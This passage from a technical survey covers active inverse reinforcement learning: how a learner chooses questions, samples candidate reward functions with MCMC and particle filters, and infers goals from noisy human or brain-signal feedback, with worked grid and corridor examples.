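(ρ − ω) · (ρ\*/ρ − ω\*/ω).

When ρ = ρ\* and ω = ω\*, the second bracket is zero, and so is λ. The learner can still find the task in practice, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

The proof uses the odds against the true task, which are the total belief in the other candidates divided by the belief in the true one. If the favourite is wrong, these odds are above 1, so the probability of a wrong favourite is at most their expected value. The odds start at N − 1 when the initial belief is uniform. The remaining step is to show that each question multiplies their expected value by at most 1 − λ.

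If some state has a W of c\* or less, the candidates disagree there enough that the answer must count against a good share of them, whichever action is right. Otherwise every state has a strong favourite action. The value of c\* rules out the same favourite everywhere, so somewhere along a chain the favourite must change between two neighbouring states. Only one candidate has different best actions in those two states, and it must hold a large part of the belief for the favourite to change. The version of the algorithm in the theorem tests this candidate by picking one of the two states at random. If the candidate is wrong, the true task has the same best action in both states, so the learner's favourite is wrong in at least one of them. If the candidate is right, the answers tend to confirm it.

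Suppose there are five actions, the expert errs 10% of the time, and the learner assumes an error rate of 20%. Then κ is 0.469 and λ is at most 0.117. For a 95% chance of finding the true task, the bound gives 79 questions with 500 candidates and 99 with 5,000, so having ten times as many candidates adds only 20 questions.

However, sparse goals rarely satisfy the neighbour condition. In the corridor of five cells, going from cell 3 to cell 4 changes the best action for two candidates. It changes from "stay" to "left" if the goal is cell 3, and from "right" to "stay" if the goal is cell 4. The condition would hold if the goals lay between the cells, since each step would then pass just one goal. The grid is further from satisfying it, because crossing from one column to the next changes the best action for all six goals in those columns, out of nine in total.

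For yes-or-no questions, Nowak's earlier theory allows up to k candidates to change at each link, but the bound grows with k log n for n candidates. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) gives several examples in which k grows at least as fast as the square root of n, which makes this bound very loose. A square grid under the sideways-first rule has the same problem, because a grid with m cells on each side has m² goals and k is 2m.

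Without the neighbour condition, Melo and Lopes ask about the state with the lowest W. Their guarantee then applies only while some state has a W of c\* or less.

The list also has to be restricted. Every policy is the best one for some reward function, so a learner that considers all reward functions has to consider all policies. The small grid has 5⁹ policies, or nearly two million. The learner would then learn nothing about other cells from an answer about one cell, and choosing questions carefully would hardly help.

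### Ten questions for 16,875 states

In their experiments, Melo and Lopes gave the learner 500 candidate reward functions, always including the true one, and allowed it 100 queries. They ran each problem 200 times. The probability of a wrong answer was 0.1, and the learner was given this value. The theorem does not cover these tests, because the error model was exact and the problems had ties.

The largest problem was a driving simulation with 16,875 states and five actions, in which the learner needed only about 10 questions to single out the right reward function. It needed about 20 in a 900-state grid of nine rooms, some of them traps with a single exit. Melo and Lopes suggest that the grid's sparse reward made it harder, since the other candidate rewards were similarly sparse and many may have led to the same actions across large areas.

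The learner did better on these large problems than on random ones with 50 or 100 states, which had no structure to exploit. But there were always 500 candidate goals. The experiments therefore show that a large state space does not necessarily require many questions. They do not test what happens when each new state adds another possible goal, as in the grid.

Melo and Lopes compared GBS-IRL with two other ways of choosing questions. Imitation query-by-committee (IQBC) asks about the state where the candidates' best actions are most evenly spread, as measured by entropy. It did about as well as GBS-IRL when there were few actions but fell behind as the number grew. Expected myopic gain calculates how much the learner would gain from each possible answer. On problems with 10 states, it was slightly less accurate than GBS-IRL and took many times longer to compute, so they left it out of the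 larger tests.

### Yes, no, or a number

The expert can also give evaluative feedback by answering questions such as "Is action a right in state x?" Each state-action pair then becomes a separate yes-or-no question, so Nowak's original theory applies directly and ties cause no difficulty. When the expert has to name an action instead, a tie can easily push c\* up to 1. For that case, Melo and Lopes have a version of the method that stops once it has found at least one best action in every state, even if it cannot tell which candidate is true.

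The learner can also ask for the reward in a state. It then raises its belief in candidate goals whose reward there is close to the answer and lowers its belief in the rest. To choose the question, it first finds the state where knowing the right action would be most useful. It groups the candidates by their best action in that state, then asks for the reward in whichever state would best distinguish the groups.

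Asking about the state that best splits the candidate goals works badly with a sparse reward. If the goal could be any of N cells, asking for the reward in one cell will almost always get the answer 0, which rules out only that cell. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) includes a comparable problem on a line, where no method can beat checking the possibilities one by one. If a single question could cover a stretch of the line, log₂ N questions would be enough. Questions about actions can do this, since the answer "right" counts against every goal to the left.

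Melo and Lopes tested reward questions on a 19-by-10 grid. With a reward only at the goal, the learner improved slowly, and choosing the questions helped only a little. When they reshaped the reward so that other cells also indicated the way to the goal, the learner improved extremely fast, even from random questions. A person who can supply such rewards must already know a lot about how to reach the goal.

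### When the learner already knows enough

Finding the true goal can take more questions than learning to act well. If two candidate goals have the same best action in every state the learner is likely to visit, it gains nothing by telling them apart. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) therefore choose questions by what the answers reveal about the learner's mistakes. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with high probability, the learner's policy earns almost as much reward as the best one.

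Their method labels each alternative to the learner's chosen action according to whether switching to it would gain nothing, a little or a lot. It then asks the expert for a demonstration starting from the state expected to reveal the most about these labels. The expert acts for several steps instead of naming one action. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats single-action answers as a limitation. For example, it is easier to drive for a while than to name the right action at many separate moments.

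Bajgar and colleagues also show how a poorly chosen measure of uncertainty can stop learning. One earlier method selects starting states from which the expert's actions are hard to predict. Their test grid includes a jail cell that the agent can never leave. Every action there is equally useless, so the expert picks at random and remains unpredictable however much the learner knows. The learner can therefore keep asking about the jail forever. GBS-IRL would avoid this problem if it allowed for ties, because every action in the jail is a best action for every candidate, which makes W equal to 1.

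Melo and Lopes's theorem gives a guarantee that allows for wrong answers. Bajgar and colleagues overlook it when they say that no earlier method that handles noisy demonstrations comes with a theoretical guarantee. Their own guarantee differs because it covers how well the learner acts. It also uses a more realistic error model, in which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the rules of the world in which it watches the expert. Different rules can reveal different parts of the reward function. The learner's worst-case loss shrinks at a rate that does not depend on how many such worlds are available. For a world outside the available set, some loss may remain no matter how long the learner watches.

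### The task as a hidden state

All these rules are greedy, meaning the learner picks the question that looks best now without considering what it could ask afterwards. Ideally, the learner would plan the whole series of questions. This is possible in principle with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the learner cannot see the full state and has to infer it from observations. Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP*, made the task part of the hidden state and treated the person's signals as the observations.

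The learner then plans over beliefs. If b is the current belief, its value is

V(b) = R(b) + γ maxₐ Σ Pr(o | b, a) · V(b′),

where the sum runs over the possible signals o, and b′ is the belief after taking action a and receiving o. R(b) is the negative of the entropy, −Σ p ln p over all tasks, so the learner earns more as it becomes more certain. An action that teaches nothing now can still be worthwhile if it leads to a better question later.

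Woodward and Wood tested the idea with a simulated robot that could light up, lift and slide three balls. The teacher wanted one ball at one of four distances from another, which makes 24 possible tasks. Her only signal was pressing the space bar when she approved of something. The robot had to infer what each press referred to, and it assumed a 0.5% chance of an accidental press in every half-second. Every half-second, it searched through all the actions and signals possible over the next 2.5 seconds and took the action with the lowest total expected entropy. It stopped once one task had a probability above 0.98.

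Each of 22 teachers taught both this robot and one controlled by a hidden person. Both robots identified the task in every trial. The planning robot always took less than a minute, but the human-controlled one was generally faster. The people controlling it often stopped after a single press at the final distance, while the planning robot tried other distances and waited for a second press. In one trial, the teacher pressed by mistake after three seconds, and the robot picked up the wrong ball and held it until 36 seconds into the trial. Even a correct action often got no immediate response, so it took a long silence to outweigh the mistaken press. The study didn't include a greedy robot, so the results don't show how much the planning helped.

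### The price of looking ahead

The search tree grows exponentially with the number of questions planned ahead. On the small grid, the learner can ask about any of nine cells and get one of five answers, so each question adds 45 branches at every node. Planning three questions ahead produces 91,125 branches, and planning five ahead produces about 185 million. The robot could search its tree only because its world was simple and it looked just five steps ahead.

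Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, proposed using an interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), in which the learner also models the teacher as an agent with her own beliefs, including beliefs about the learner. The learner could then interrupt her to say that it has understood one point and is unsure about another. But the computation grows exponentially with the depth of these nested beliefs. They suggested sampling to keep it manageable, but knew of no effective way to control the branching over future actions and signals.

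Greedy choice avoids this, and in the grid it does only slightly worse. The centre and the top middle cell have the same W, but if answers are always correct, starting at the centre takes 1.67 questions on average and starting at the top middle takes 1.89. W doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the most popular action. Looking one question further ahead would reveal it, as would IQBC's entropy rule.

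The loss can be much larger if the learner has to act to get feedback. Suppose it is in cell 1 of the corridor and only cells 4 and 5 are still possible goals. A step right is correct for both goals, and any other action is wrong for both. The same is true in cells 2 and 3, so the person's comments cannot separate the two goals until the learner acts in cell 4. A learner that chooses each action only for the information it expects from the next comment therefore has no reason to move toward cell 4.

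Melo and Lopes argue that their greedy rule is near-optimal when the learner can ask about any state. They use a general result about problems with diminishing returns, where the expected benefit of a question can only shrink as the learner gets other answers. The corridor doesn't have diminishing returns, because walking towards cell 4 brings no benefit until the learner gets there.

### Weighing reward against information

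A learner that only wants information may keep asking when it could already be doing its job. Information-directed sampling weighs the two against each other. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, apply it to a learner that knows neither the rewards nor the rules of its world. In each episode the learner picks the policy that maximises

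expected reward + w · expected information,

where the information is the expected fall in the entropy of its belief and w sets how much that is worth. The learner runs this policy once and a fixed baseline policy once, and a person says which run was better.

In the grid with nine equally likely goals, going to one cell to see whether it is the goal has an expected reward of 0.11 and yields 0.35 nats of information. Asking about the centre earns no reward but yields 1.46 nats if the answer is reliable. When information is added to expected reward with weight w = 0.2, asking scores 0.29 and going scores 0.18, so the learner asks. After the two answers in the earlier example, the top right cell has an expected reward of 0.943, and the learner should go there.

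Qi and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward the learner loses compared with the best policy. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, they prove that the expected regret grows no faster than H²√(SAT), apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of states doubles this bound, and the bound on the average loss per episode falls as 1/√T. The proof assumes that the learner's belief eventually settles on the true environment and applies only once T is large enough, so it doesn't establish how many comparisons the learner needs to identify a goal.

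The information term also includes the reward at every step, but the learner sees only the person's judgment of the two runs. Qi and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation. It leaves this judgment out of the calculation and adds a bonus to actions whose outcomes are uncertain, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can find the policy. In a world with known rules and one hidden goal, only moves into cells that might be the goal would earn this bonus. The bonus would therefore encourage the learner to check possible goals one by one, even where a person's comment on a single move could rule out half of them.

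## Sampling candidate goals when there are too many to list

Melo and Lopes gave their learner 500 candidates, and the true one was always among them. A learner that has to draw up its own list may find far more. If exactly one of n states carries the reward, there are n candidates. If k states carry equal rewards, there are "n choose k", or n! / (k! (n − k)!):

| Rewarded states | 100 states | 10,000 states |
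|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 49,995,000 |
| 3 | 161,700 | about 167 billion |

If each of three rewards can also be either small or large, the count in the last row grows by a factor of eight. A learner cannot plan for 167 billion tasks, so it has to work with a sample. Each sampled candidate, together with its weight, is called a particle, and the set of particles approximates the full belief.

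### What a random sample misses

Suppose all 10,000 cells of a 100-by-100 grid are equally likely to be the goal, and the learner draws 100 different ones. The chance that the true goal is among them is 100 / 10,000, or 1%. For a 95% chance, the learner needs 9,500 different cells, which is nearly the whole list. If it can draw the same cell more than once, it needs about 30,000 draws.

More feedback can't add a goal that is missing from the sample, because Bayes' rule only reweights the candidates already in it. In the five-cell corridor, the four signals raised the belief in cell 4 to 0.963. If the sample contains only cells 1, 2 and 5, the same signals lead to a belief of 0.474 in each of cells 1 and 2, and 0.053 in cell 5.

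The four signals have a combined probability of 0.9⁴ = 0.656 if the goal is cell 4, and only 0.0081 if it is cell 1 or cell 2. Dividing by the total hides this, but a learner that also records the undivided probabilities can notice that none of its particles fits the signals. It cannot tell from this alone whether the goal is missing from its particles or the person makes more mistakes than the feedback model allows.

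### Drawing from an informed prior

The simplest remedy is to draw candidates from where the goal is likely to be. If a typed command correctly narrows the 10,000 cells to 500, a sample of 100 different cells from those 500 has a 20% chance of including the goal.

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the candidate goals to states that a demonstrator visited. Their method divides the demonstrated actions into groups and explains each group by a reward at one of these states and zero elsewhere. In one test on a grid of 400 cells, the demonstrations contained 75 actions, so there were at most 75 candidates. This restriction assumes that the demonstrator eventually reaches every goal. It would fail for a learner that receives comments on its own moves, because that learner may not have reached the goal yet.

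A prior can also describe what reward functions usually look like. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a Laplace distribution when most rewards are negligible. For problems with a few high-reward goal states, they suggest a Beta distribution, which favours values at both ends of the range. But their formula is symmetric, so in a world with 100 states it would give about 50 of them more than half the maximum reward. A sparse task needs a version weighted towards low rewards.

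Even that may not be enough if each state's reward is drawn independently. If each of 100 states has a 1/100 chance of carrying the reward, only 37% of draws have exactly one rewarded state, and another 37% have none. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses a Dirichlet distribution, under which the rewards are never negative and always add up to 1. With parameters far below 1, this distribution puts nearly all of the reward on a few states. When the learner knows there is one goal, it can draw the goal state directly.

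### A random walk over reward functions

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can sample from the belief without listing every candidate goal. It holds one candidate at a time and picks a neighbouring candidate at random. It always moves to a more probable neighbour, and it moves to a less probable one with probability equal to the neighbour's probability divided by the current candidate's. In the long run, the share of steps spent at each candidate equals the belief in it. The method never has to compute the total over all candidates, because that total cancels in the ratio.

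After two signals in the corridor, the belief was 0.692 in cell 4 and 0.077 in each other cell. From cell 4, the walk proposes cell 3 or cell 5 and accepts the move with probability 0.077 / 0.692, or one in nine, so it stays in cell 4 for nine steps on average. It always accepts a move from cell 3 to cell 4.

Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, moves between reward vectors, which contain one number for each state. It assumes an expert who chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(α Q\*(s, a)). Here Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and α is the learner's confidence in the expert. The algorithm runs as follows:

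1. Pick a random reward vector and compute its best policy π.
2. Pick a neighbouring vector at random.
3. Calculate the value of every action under the new vector, assuming that the expert follows π afterwards. If no action beats the one π chooses, π is still the best policy.
4. Otherwise, improve π by policy iteration, which alternates between calculating a policy's values and switching to better actions. Since the rewards have barely changed, a few rounds are usually enough.
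5. Move to the new vector with a probability of min(1, ratio of the two posterior probabilities), and return to step 2.

For a uniform prior over N states, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk gets within ε of the right distribution in on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They consider this harmless because the learner can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But if α stays fixed, smaller rewards also make the expert's choices more random under the model, so each observed action is weaker evidence as N grows. The bound also leaves out a very large constant, which includes a factor of e⁴⁰ (more than 10¹⁷) when α = 1, γ = 0.9 and the largest reward is 1/N, so the theorem shows how the number of steps grows but doesn't give a usable estimate of it.

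In tests with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk recovered rewards and policies more accurately than an earlier IRL algorithm. The true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution, so practically every state had a nonzero reward. In simulated dungeon games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar states outperformed priors that treated each state's reward separately.

A strictly sparse prior would stop PolicyWalk from moving. To get from a reward in cell 4 to a reward in cell 5, it has to pass through vectors that reward both cells or neither, which have zero prior probability. The walk needs a different kind of neighbour, such as the same task with its goal one cell further along. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a walk of this kind over a discrete set of reward functions. For each proposed neighbour, it starts value iteration from the previous solution.

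Bajgar and colleagues still used PolicyWalk in 2025 for a structured environment, but where every state had its own random reward, they used ValueWalk, a faster method from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). ValueWalk samples action values and converts them into rewards, so it doesn't have to plan for each new reward function. They restarted the chain after every new demonstration, with 100 warm-up steps and between 200 and 1,000 samples. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* thins its 200 samples to 50 because successive samples are similar.

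These systems rely on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to choose its moves. This works for rewards that can change gradually, but not for a goal that is either in a cell or not, because the posterior then has no slope to use. The researchers also tried variational inference, which needs less computation and fits a distribution of a fixed form to the belief, but its uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing questions.

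### Why neighbouring goals are easy to find and hard to separate

Moving the goal by one cell makes sense because the best behaviour is almost the same for neighbouring goals. If two goals are side by side in columns 50 and 51 of an open 100-by-100 grid, the same moves are best for either goal from any cell to the left or right of both columns. The best actions differ only within those two columns, which make up 200 of the 10,000 cells. For goals three columns and three rows apart, the best actions differ in 784 cells and are the same in the other 92% of the grid.

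A candidate close to the true goal can therefore guide the search. With 100 random particles on this grid, the closest one is about six moves from the true goal on average. That particle predicts most of the person's comments correctly, so its weight tends to rise, and the learner can search for better candidates near it.

The same similarity slows the final choice. If the comments fall on random cells, only one in 50 is about a cell where the neighbouring goals differ, and even there some comments don't help to tell the goals apart. In column 50, a step up or down towards the goal's row is right for both goals, so only a comment on a sideways step or on staying put can separate them. The learner has to go to these cells or ask about them, as in the previous section.

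Walls can also make adjacent cells very different goals, since reaching two cells on opposite sides of a long wall may require opposite moves across much of the grid. Local proposals should therefore use distance in moves. For tasks with several rewarded cells, a neighbour can be the same set with one cell shifted by one move.

### Keeping a population of particles

A particle filter updates many candidates at once and replaces those that fit badly. Lee, Simmons and Admoni, in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, use one in a system that teaches people what a robot is trying to do. Their particles represent what a person might believe about the robot's reward function, but the algorithm can track a robot's beliefs about a person's goal in the same way:

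1. Draw a set of particles and give them equal weights.
2. After each observation, multiply each weight by a number that measures how well the particle fits it, then divide by the total.
3. Calculate the effective sample size, 1 / Σw². It is 100 for 100 equal weights. If one particle holds 0.9 of the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, it falls to 1.2.
4. If it drops below a threshold, draw a new set in proportion to the weights. Strong particles get several copies and weak ones tend to disappear.
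5. If the total weight before division is very low, none of the particles fits well. In that case, add fresh ones that agree with the latest observation.

Copies alone would add no new candidates, so Lee and colleagues shift each copy by a small random amount, as described in the paper's supplementary material. Resampling too rarely leaves most particles with almost no weight, while resampling too often crowds them into one place. Their teaching method reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Because this result tests the whole method, it does not show how accurately the filter tracked people's beliefs.

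For a sparse task, shifting a copy means moving its goal to a nearby cell. Dropping low-weight particles can discard a candidate close to the true goal, as the corridor shows. In the sample of cells 1, 2 and 5, cell 5 has the lowest weight although it is next to the true goal. Goals 4 and 5 have different best actions only in cells 4 and 5, and three of the four comments were about moves from those cells. Comments that distinguish neighbouring goals greatly lower the weight of a goal that is close but wrong. A learner should therefore keep drawing some candidates from more distant cells.

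The learner also has to check every new particle against the earlier feedback, because otherwise it would have no basis for weighting that particle. If cell 4 enters the sample after the fourth signal, the learner replays the signals and finds that cell 4 fits them 81 times as well as cell 1 or cell 2.

If the learner searches some areas more often than others, it should also divide each new particle's weight by the probability of drawing it. Suppose half of the new draws come from 25 cells around the current favourite and half from the whole grid of 10,000. The learner is then about 400 times as likely to draw a given cell near the favourite as one elsewhere. A particle from elsewhere must therefore start with about 400 times the weight of one near the favourite. Otherwise, the cells near the favourite would gain weight just because the learner drew them more often. Drawing from one distribution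 and reweighting to represent another is called importance sampling.

*A Bayesian Method for Learning POMDP Observation Parameters* (Atrash and Pineau, 2010) describes a simpler way to replace weak models, tested on a simulated voice-controlled wheelchair. The system kept 20 models of how the user's commands might sound to it. At each step, an expert named the right action, and the system shifted the distribution from which it drew new models towards those that had chosen the same action. Every 1,000 steps, it replaced the three least likely models with new draws. Its choices came to match the expert's more often. However, the system was given the reward function and only had to learn how to interpret the commands.

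### A learner that samples whole worlds

Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, built a learner that has to infer both the rewards and the transition probabilities, and can't see directly which state it is in. Each of its particles is therefore a complete POMDP, with its own rewards, transition probabilities and observation probabilities.

The learner draws 50 such models and computes an approximate policy for each. Before it acts, it calculates the expected loss, or Bayes risk, of every available action:

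loss(a) = Σ wᵢ · [Qᵢ(aᵢ\*) − Qᵢ(a)],

where wᵢ is the weight of model i, Qᵢ gives the value of an action under that model, and aᵢ\* is the best action under it. If the smallest loss is less than the cost ξ of asking, the learner takes that action. Otherwise it asks an expert what to do.

For example, suppose a learner in cell 3 of the corridor assigns probability 0.7 to the goal being cell 1 and 0.3 to it being cell 5. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth 0.9, and setting off in the wrong direction is worth 0.729. The expected loss is therefore 0.3 × 0.171 = 0.051 for stepping left and 0.120 for stepping right. The learner steps left if the penalty for asking a question is 0.1, but asks if the penalty is 0.03. It would accept a larger penalty for asking if a wrong step led into a trap.

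The expert's answer changes the weights. In the experiments, the learner assumed an error probability of 0.3, so it multiplied a model's weight by 0.7 if the model agreed with the answer and by 0.3 if it did not. This weighting also allows for mistakes in the approximate policies. Eliminating every model that disagreed could soon leave none of the 50.

After every 100 interactions, or sooner if all the weights are low, the learner draws a new set of models:

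1. It samples a sequence of states it may have passed through, then samples transition and observation probabilities that fit this sequence. It repeats both steps several times.
2. It samples the rewards either from the original prior or from a version of the prior shifted towards the average of the previous models. It adds some random variation in both cases.
3. It solves each new model, replays the history up to every past question, and weights the model by how well its choices match the expert's answers.

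The learner searches more widely for rewards when the best earlier model matches fewer of the expert's answers. If that model fails to match 40% of the answers, the learner starts from the original prior 40% of the time. As the models improve, more proposals come from near earlier models.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues say the weights correct for this way of drawing reward models. But their formula uses only each model's fit to the expert's answers and leaves out the probability of drawing it. The earlier answers therefore influence both the draw and the weight, which favours reward models similar to the old ones more than Bayes' rule would.

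### Estimating a loss takes fewer samples than finding the goal

The learner's guarantee starts from the number of models it needs to estimate an expected loss. If Δ is the range of the rewards, including the cost of a question, then

(Δ² / (2(1 − γ)²ε²)) · ln(1/δ)

independent samples keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. This assumes that the learner solves each model exactly.

This formula does not depend on the number of candidates. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, an action can lose at most 1, so the factor Δ²/(1 − γ)² becomes 1. An error of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05 then require about 150 samples. In a grid with 10,000 equally likely goal cells, 150 different cells have only a 1.5% chance of including the true goal, so a small sample can show which action is safest on average without including the true task.

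However, the samples have to come from the current belief. As feedback concentrates the belief on a few cells, samples drawn at the start soon stop representing it, so the learner still needs MCMC or resampling to find those cells.

A second theorem covers the whole course of learning. If each action is within ξ of the best one with probability 1 − δ, the learner's expected value is at least

η · (V\* − ξ/(1 − γ)) + (1 − η) · R_min/(1 − γ), with η = (1 − δ)(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

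V\* is the best possible value and R_min is the lowest reward. For the bottom left corner of the three-by-three grid, V\* is 0.729. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, ξ = 0.01 and R_min = 0, the guarantee is only 0.41. The proof assumes that one bad decision can trap the learner forever, which is impossible in that grid.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also argue that the learner asks only finitely many questions, because each answer rules out at least one model. With 10,000 candidates, this bound would allow 9,999 questions. The argument doesn't quite match the algorithm, which lowers the weight of a model that is inconsistent with an answer but doesn't rule it out.

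In practice, 50 samples gave good results, although the first bound suggested more than 3,000. The bound also does not strictly apply to MCMC samples, because they are not independent.

### What the sampled worlds could and could not learn

The researchers first tried the learner on a dialogue task with four possible reward models, few enough for standard methods to plan over all of them. The Bayes-risk rule did about as well as those methods. With 48 models, the standard methods produced poor policies.

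They then tested six standard problems with between 2 and 26 states, running each problem ten times for 5,000 interactions. The learner kept its rewards fairly steady by asking for help early on, and it generally asked less often as it learned. In a problem with two doors and a hidden tiger, it finished 60 points ahead of a learner that never asked, and in a 25-state grid it finished 125 points ahead. The learner that never asked kept drawing its rewards from the prior, so this comparison shows the value of asking the expert but not of the sampling method.

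On two problems that require specific sequences of moves, performance sometimes dipped during learning. The researchers attribute these dips to the many separate groups of models that fit the evidence fairly well. A local search can settle in one group and miss a better one.

The method could learn transitions and observations in larger worlds, but inferring rewards from the expert's answers alone started to become intractable beyond 26 states and five actions. The expert was a simulated policy computed from the true model, so the study doesn't show how the learner would handle human answers. The study also didn't limit its reward models to sparse ones. A learner that knows the rules and looks for a single goal has a much smaller space to search.

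### Sampling policies from demonstrations

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describe two Monte Carlo methods for inferring rewards from demonstrations. The simpler method draws reward functions from the prior and weights them by how well they predict the demonstrated actions. In a five-state chain, it became very inefficient with long demonstrations, because they narrow the posterior and few draws from the prior fall where the posterior is high.

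Their alternative starts with policies. It draws K policies from the belief about how the demonstrator acts, then calculates how much value each policy would lose under each candidate reward function. Reward functions under which a policy loses little become more probable. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated values is at most

(1 / ((1 − γ)√K)) · (2 + ½√(ln K)).

With γ = 0.9, 10,000 sampled policies give an error bound of 0.35, on a scale where values can reach 10. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many policies.

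K is the number of policies, and the theorem assumes a finite set of reward functions that the method can enumerate, so it doesn't determine how many to sample when the set is too large. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf suggest drawing N reward functions from the prior, but the sample can still miss a sparse goal. In the chain, the policy-based method made much better use of long demonstrations but took a constant factor longer to compute.

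### The price of a new candidate

Each new candidate goal normally needs its own plan. On an open 100-by-100 grid, value iteration takes up to 198 sweeps, because rewards spread by one move per sweep and opposite corners are 198 moves apart. Planning for 100 particles therefore takes up to 198 million state updates, compared with up to 19.8 billion for all 10,000 goals. If the learner replaces half of its 100 particles, it must compute another 50 plans at each resampling.

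Computing plans in advance can save time when the same candidates recur. Michini and How's method took 15.3 seconds to prepare and then 0.21 seconds per iteration. PolicyWalk-style Bayesian IRL took 0.56 seconds to prepare and 3.27 seconds per iteration, so it had taken longer in total by the fifth iteration. The programs were not optimised, so these times show only a general pattern. Lee and colleagues computed policies for 2,500 reward functions in advance and matched each particle to the closest reward function. This is riskier for sparse goals, because the closest stored goal may be wrong in the cells that matter.

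Starting from the solution for a neighbouring goal can also save work, but how much depends on whether the learner reuses the values or the policy. When the goal moves by one cell, nearly all the values change, and the correction still spreads by only one move per sweep. But the old policy is already right in 98% of the cells, and PolicyWalk takes advantage of this by starting from that policy.

The learner doesn't need a separate plan for each candidate goal if moves always succeed and there is only one goal. A step is then right when it starts a shortest path to that goal. To interpret a comment, the learner can search outwards from each cell it could have moved to and record the distance to every other cell. On the grid, this takes at most five searches of 10,000 cells, which together cover every possible goal. Listing all 10,000 candidates is then practical, and sampling is useful mainly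 when the task has several rewarded cells. This shortcut doesn't work if moves can fail, because the shortest path may no longer be the best one.

A learner that has to stop asking and act also needs only one plan. Ramachandran and Amir show that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the best policy for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. If the candidates are sparse and all give the same reward, each cell's average reward is proportional to the probability that the cell is rewarded. The result requires all candidates to share the same transition rules, so it doesn't apply directly when reaching the goal ends the episode.

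The number of combinations grows further if the learner doesn't know what the person's signals mean. *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011) describes a learner that starts with some signals it knows and infers the task, the way the person gives feedback, and the meaning of unfamiliar words or gestures at the same time. The paper reports computational results in which the learner learned the task from noisy and ambiguous feedback. If each of five unknown words could mean either "correct" or "incorrect", there are 32 possible vocabularies, and 10,000 goals become 320,000 combinations of goal and vocabulary. The learner still has only 10,000 MDPs to solve, because the meaning of a word doesn't affect the best way to reach a goal.

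## A brain-controlled cursor that must also learn what the signals mean

A learner can list every possible vocabulary if the person uses a handful of distinct words, but not if the feedback is a recording of brain activity, which never looks exactly the same twice. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) describes a learner designed for this situation. A cursor moves around a five-by-five grid while a person watches and mentally judges each move. Any of the 25 cells may be the goal. After every move, the learner receives a brain signal that means either "correct" or "incorrect", but it doesn't know which signals mean which.

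Grizou's doctoral thesis, *Learning from unlabeled interaction frames* (2014), illustrates the problem with a maze. One exit hides a treasure. An old man knows which exit it is and tells you which way to go at every junction, but in a language you don't speak. If you know where all the exits are, you can still find the right one by supposing the treasure is at each exit in turn and working out what his words would then mean. For most exits, the meaning of his words would have to change from one junction to the next.

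### A brain signal for errors

When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, the error-related potential, which electroencephalography (EEG) can record through electrodes on the scalp. According to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, the response also occurs when people watch a machine make a mistake. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, reviewed more than a decade of research and found consistent evidence that a computer can detect the response from a single occurrence. A person can therefore give evaluative feedback without pressing a button or speaking.

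Normally, the computer first needs a calibration session. For 30 to 40 minutes the person watches a device whose goal the experimenter knows, so the experimenter can label each recording as "correct" or "incorrect". The computer uses these recordings to fit a decoder, a program that labels new signals with around 80% accuracy. Brain signals differ between people and drift over time, so the session often has to be repeated. Grizou and colleagues wanted to avoid the calibration session.

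### One set of labels for each goal

The learner knows the grid, so for any candidate goal it can work out which of its past moves were right. This gives it 25 ways to label the same recordings. If the person uses the signals consistently, similar signals should share a label under the true goal and have mixed labels under a wrong one.

The corridor of five cells shows how this works. Suppose the goal is cell 4, and the learner makes the same four moves as before. Each signal is now a single number whose meaning the learner doesn't know:

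| Move | Signal | If the goal is 1, 2 or 3 | If the goal is 4 | If the goal is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from 3 | 8 | incorrect | correct | correct |
| Right from 4 | 2 | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| Left from 5 | 9 | correct | correct | incorrect |
| Stay in 4 | 7 | incorrect | correct | incorrect |

If the goal is cell 4, "correct" covers 7, 8 and 9, and "incorrect" covers 2. If it is cell 5, "correct" covers both 8 and 2. If it is one of the first three cells, "incorrect" covers 2, 7 and 8. Cell 4 separates high numbers from low ones most cleanly, and would do so even if this person's low numbers meant "correct", so the learner can find the goal and the meaning of the signals together.

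Neighbouring goals are again the hardest to tell apart. The five-by-five grid has 105 cell-action pairs in which the action doesn't run into the outer wall. If a move counts as correct whenever it leads towards the goal, two goals in adjacent cells give different labels for only 12 of these pairs.

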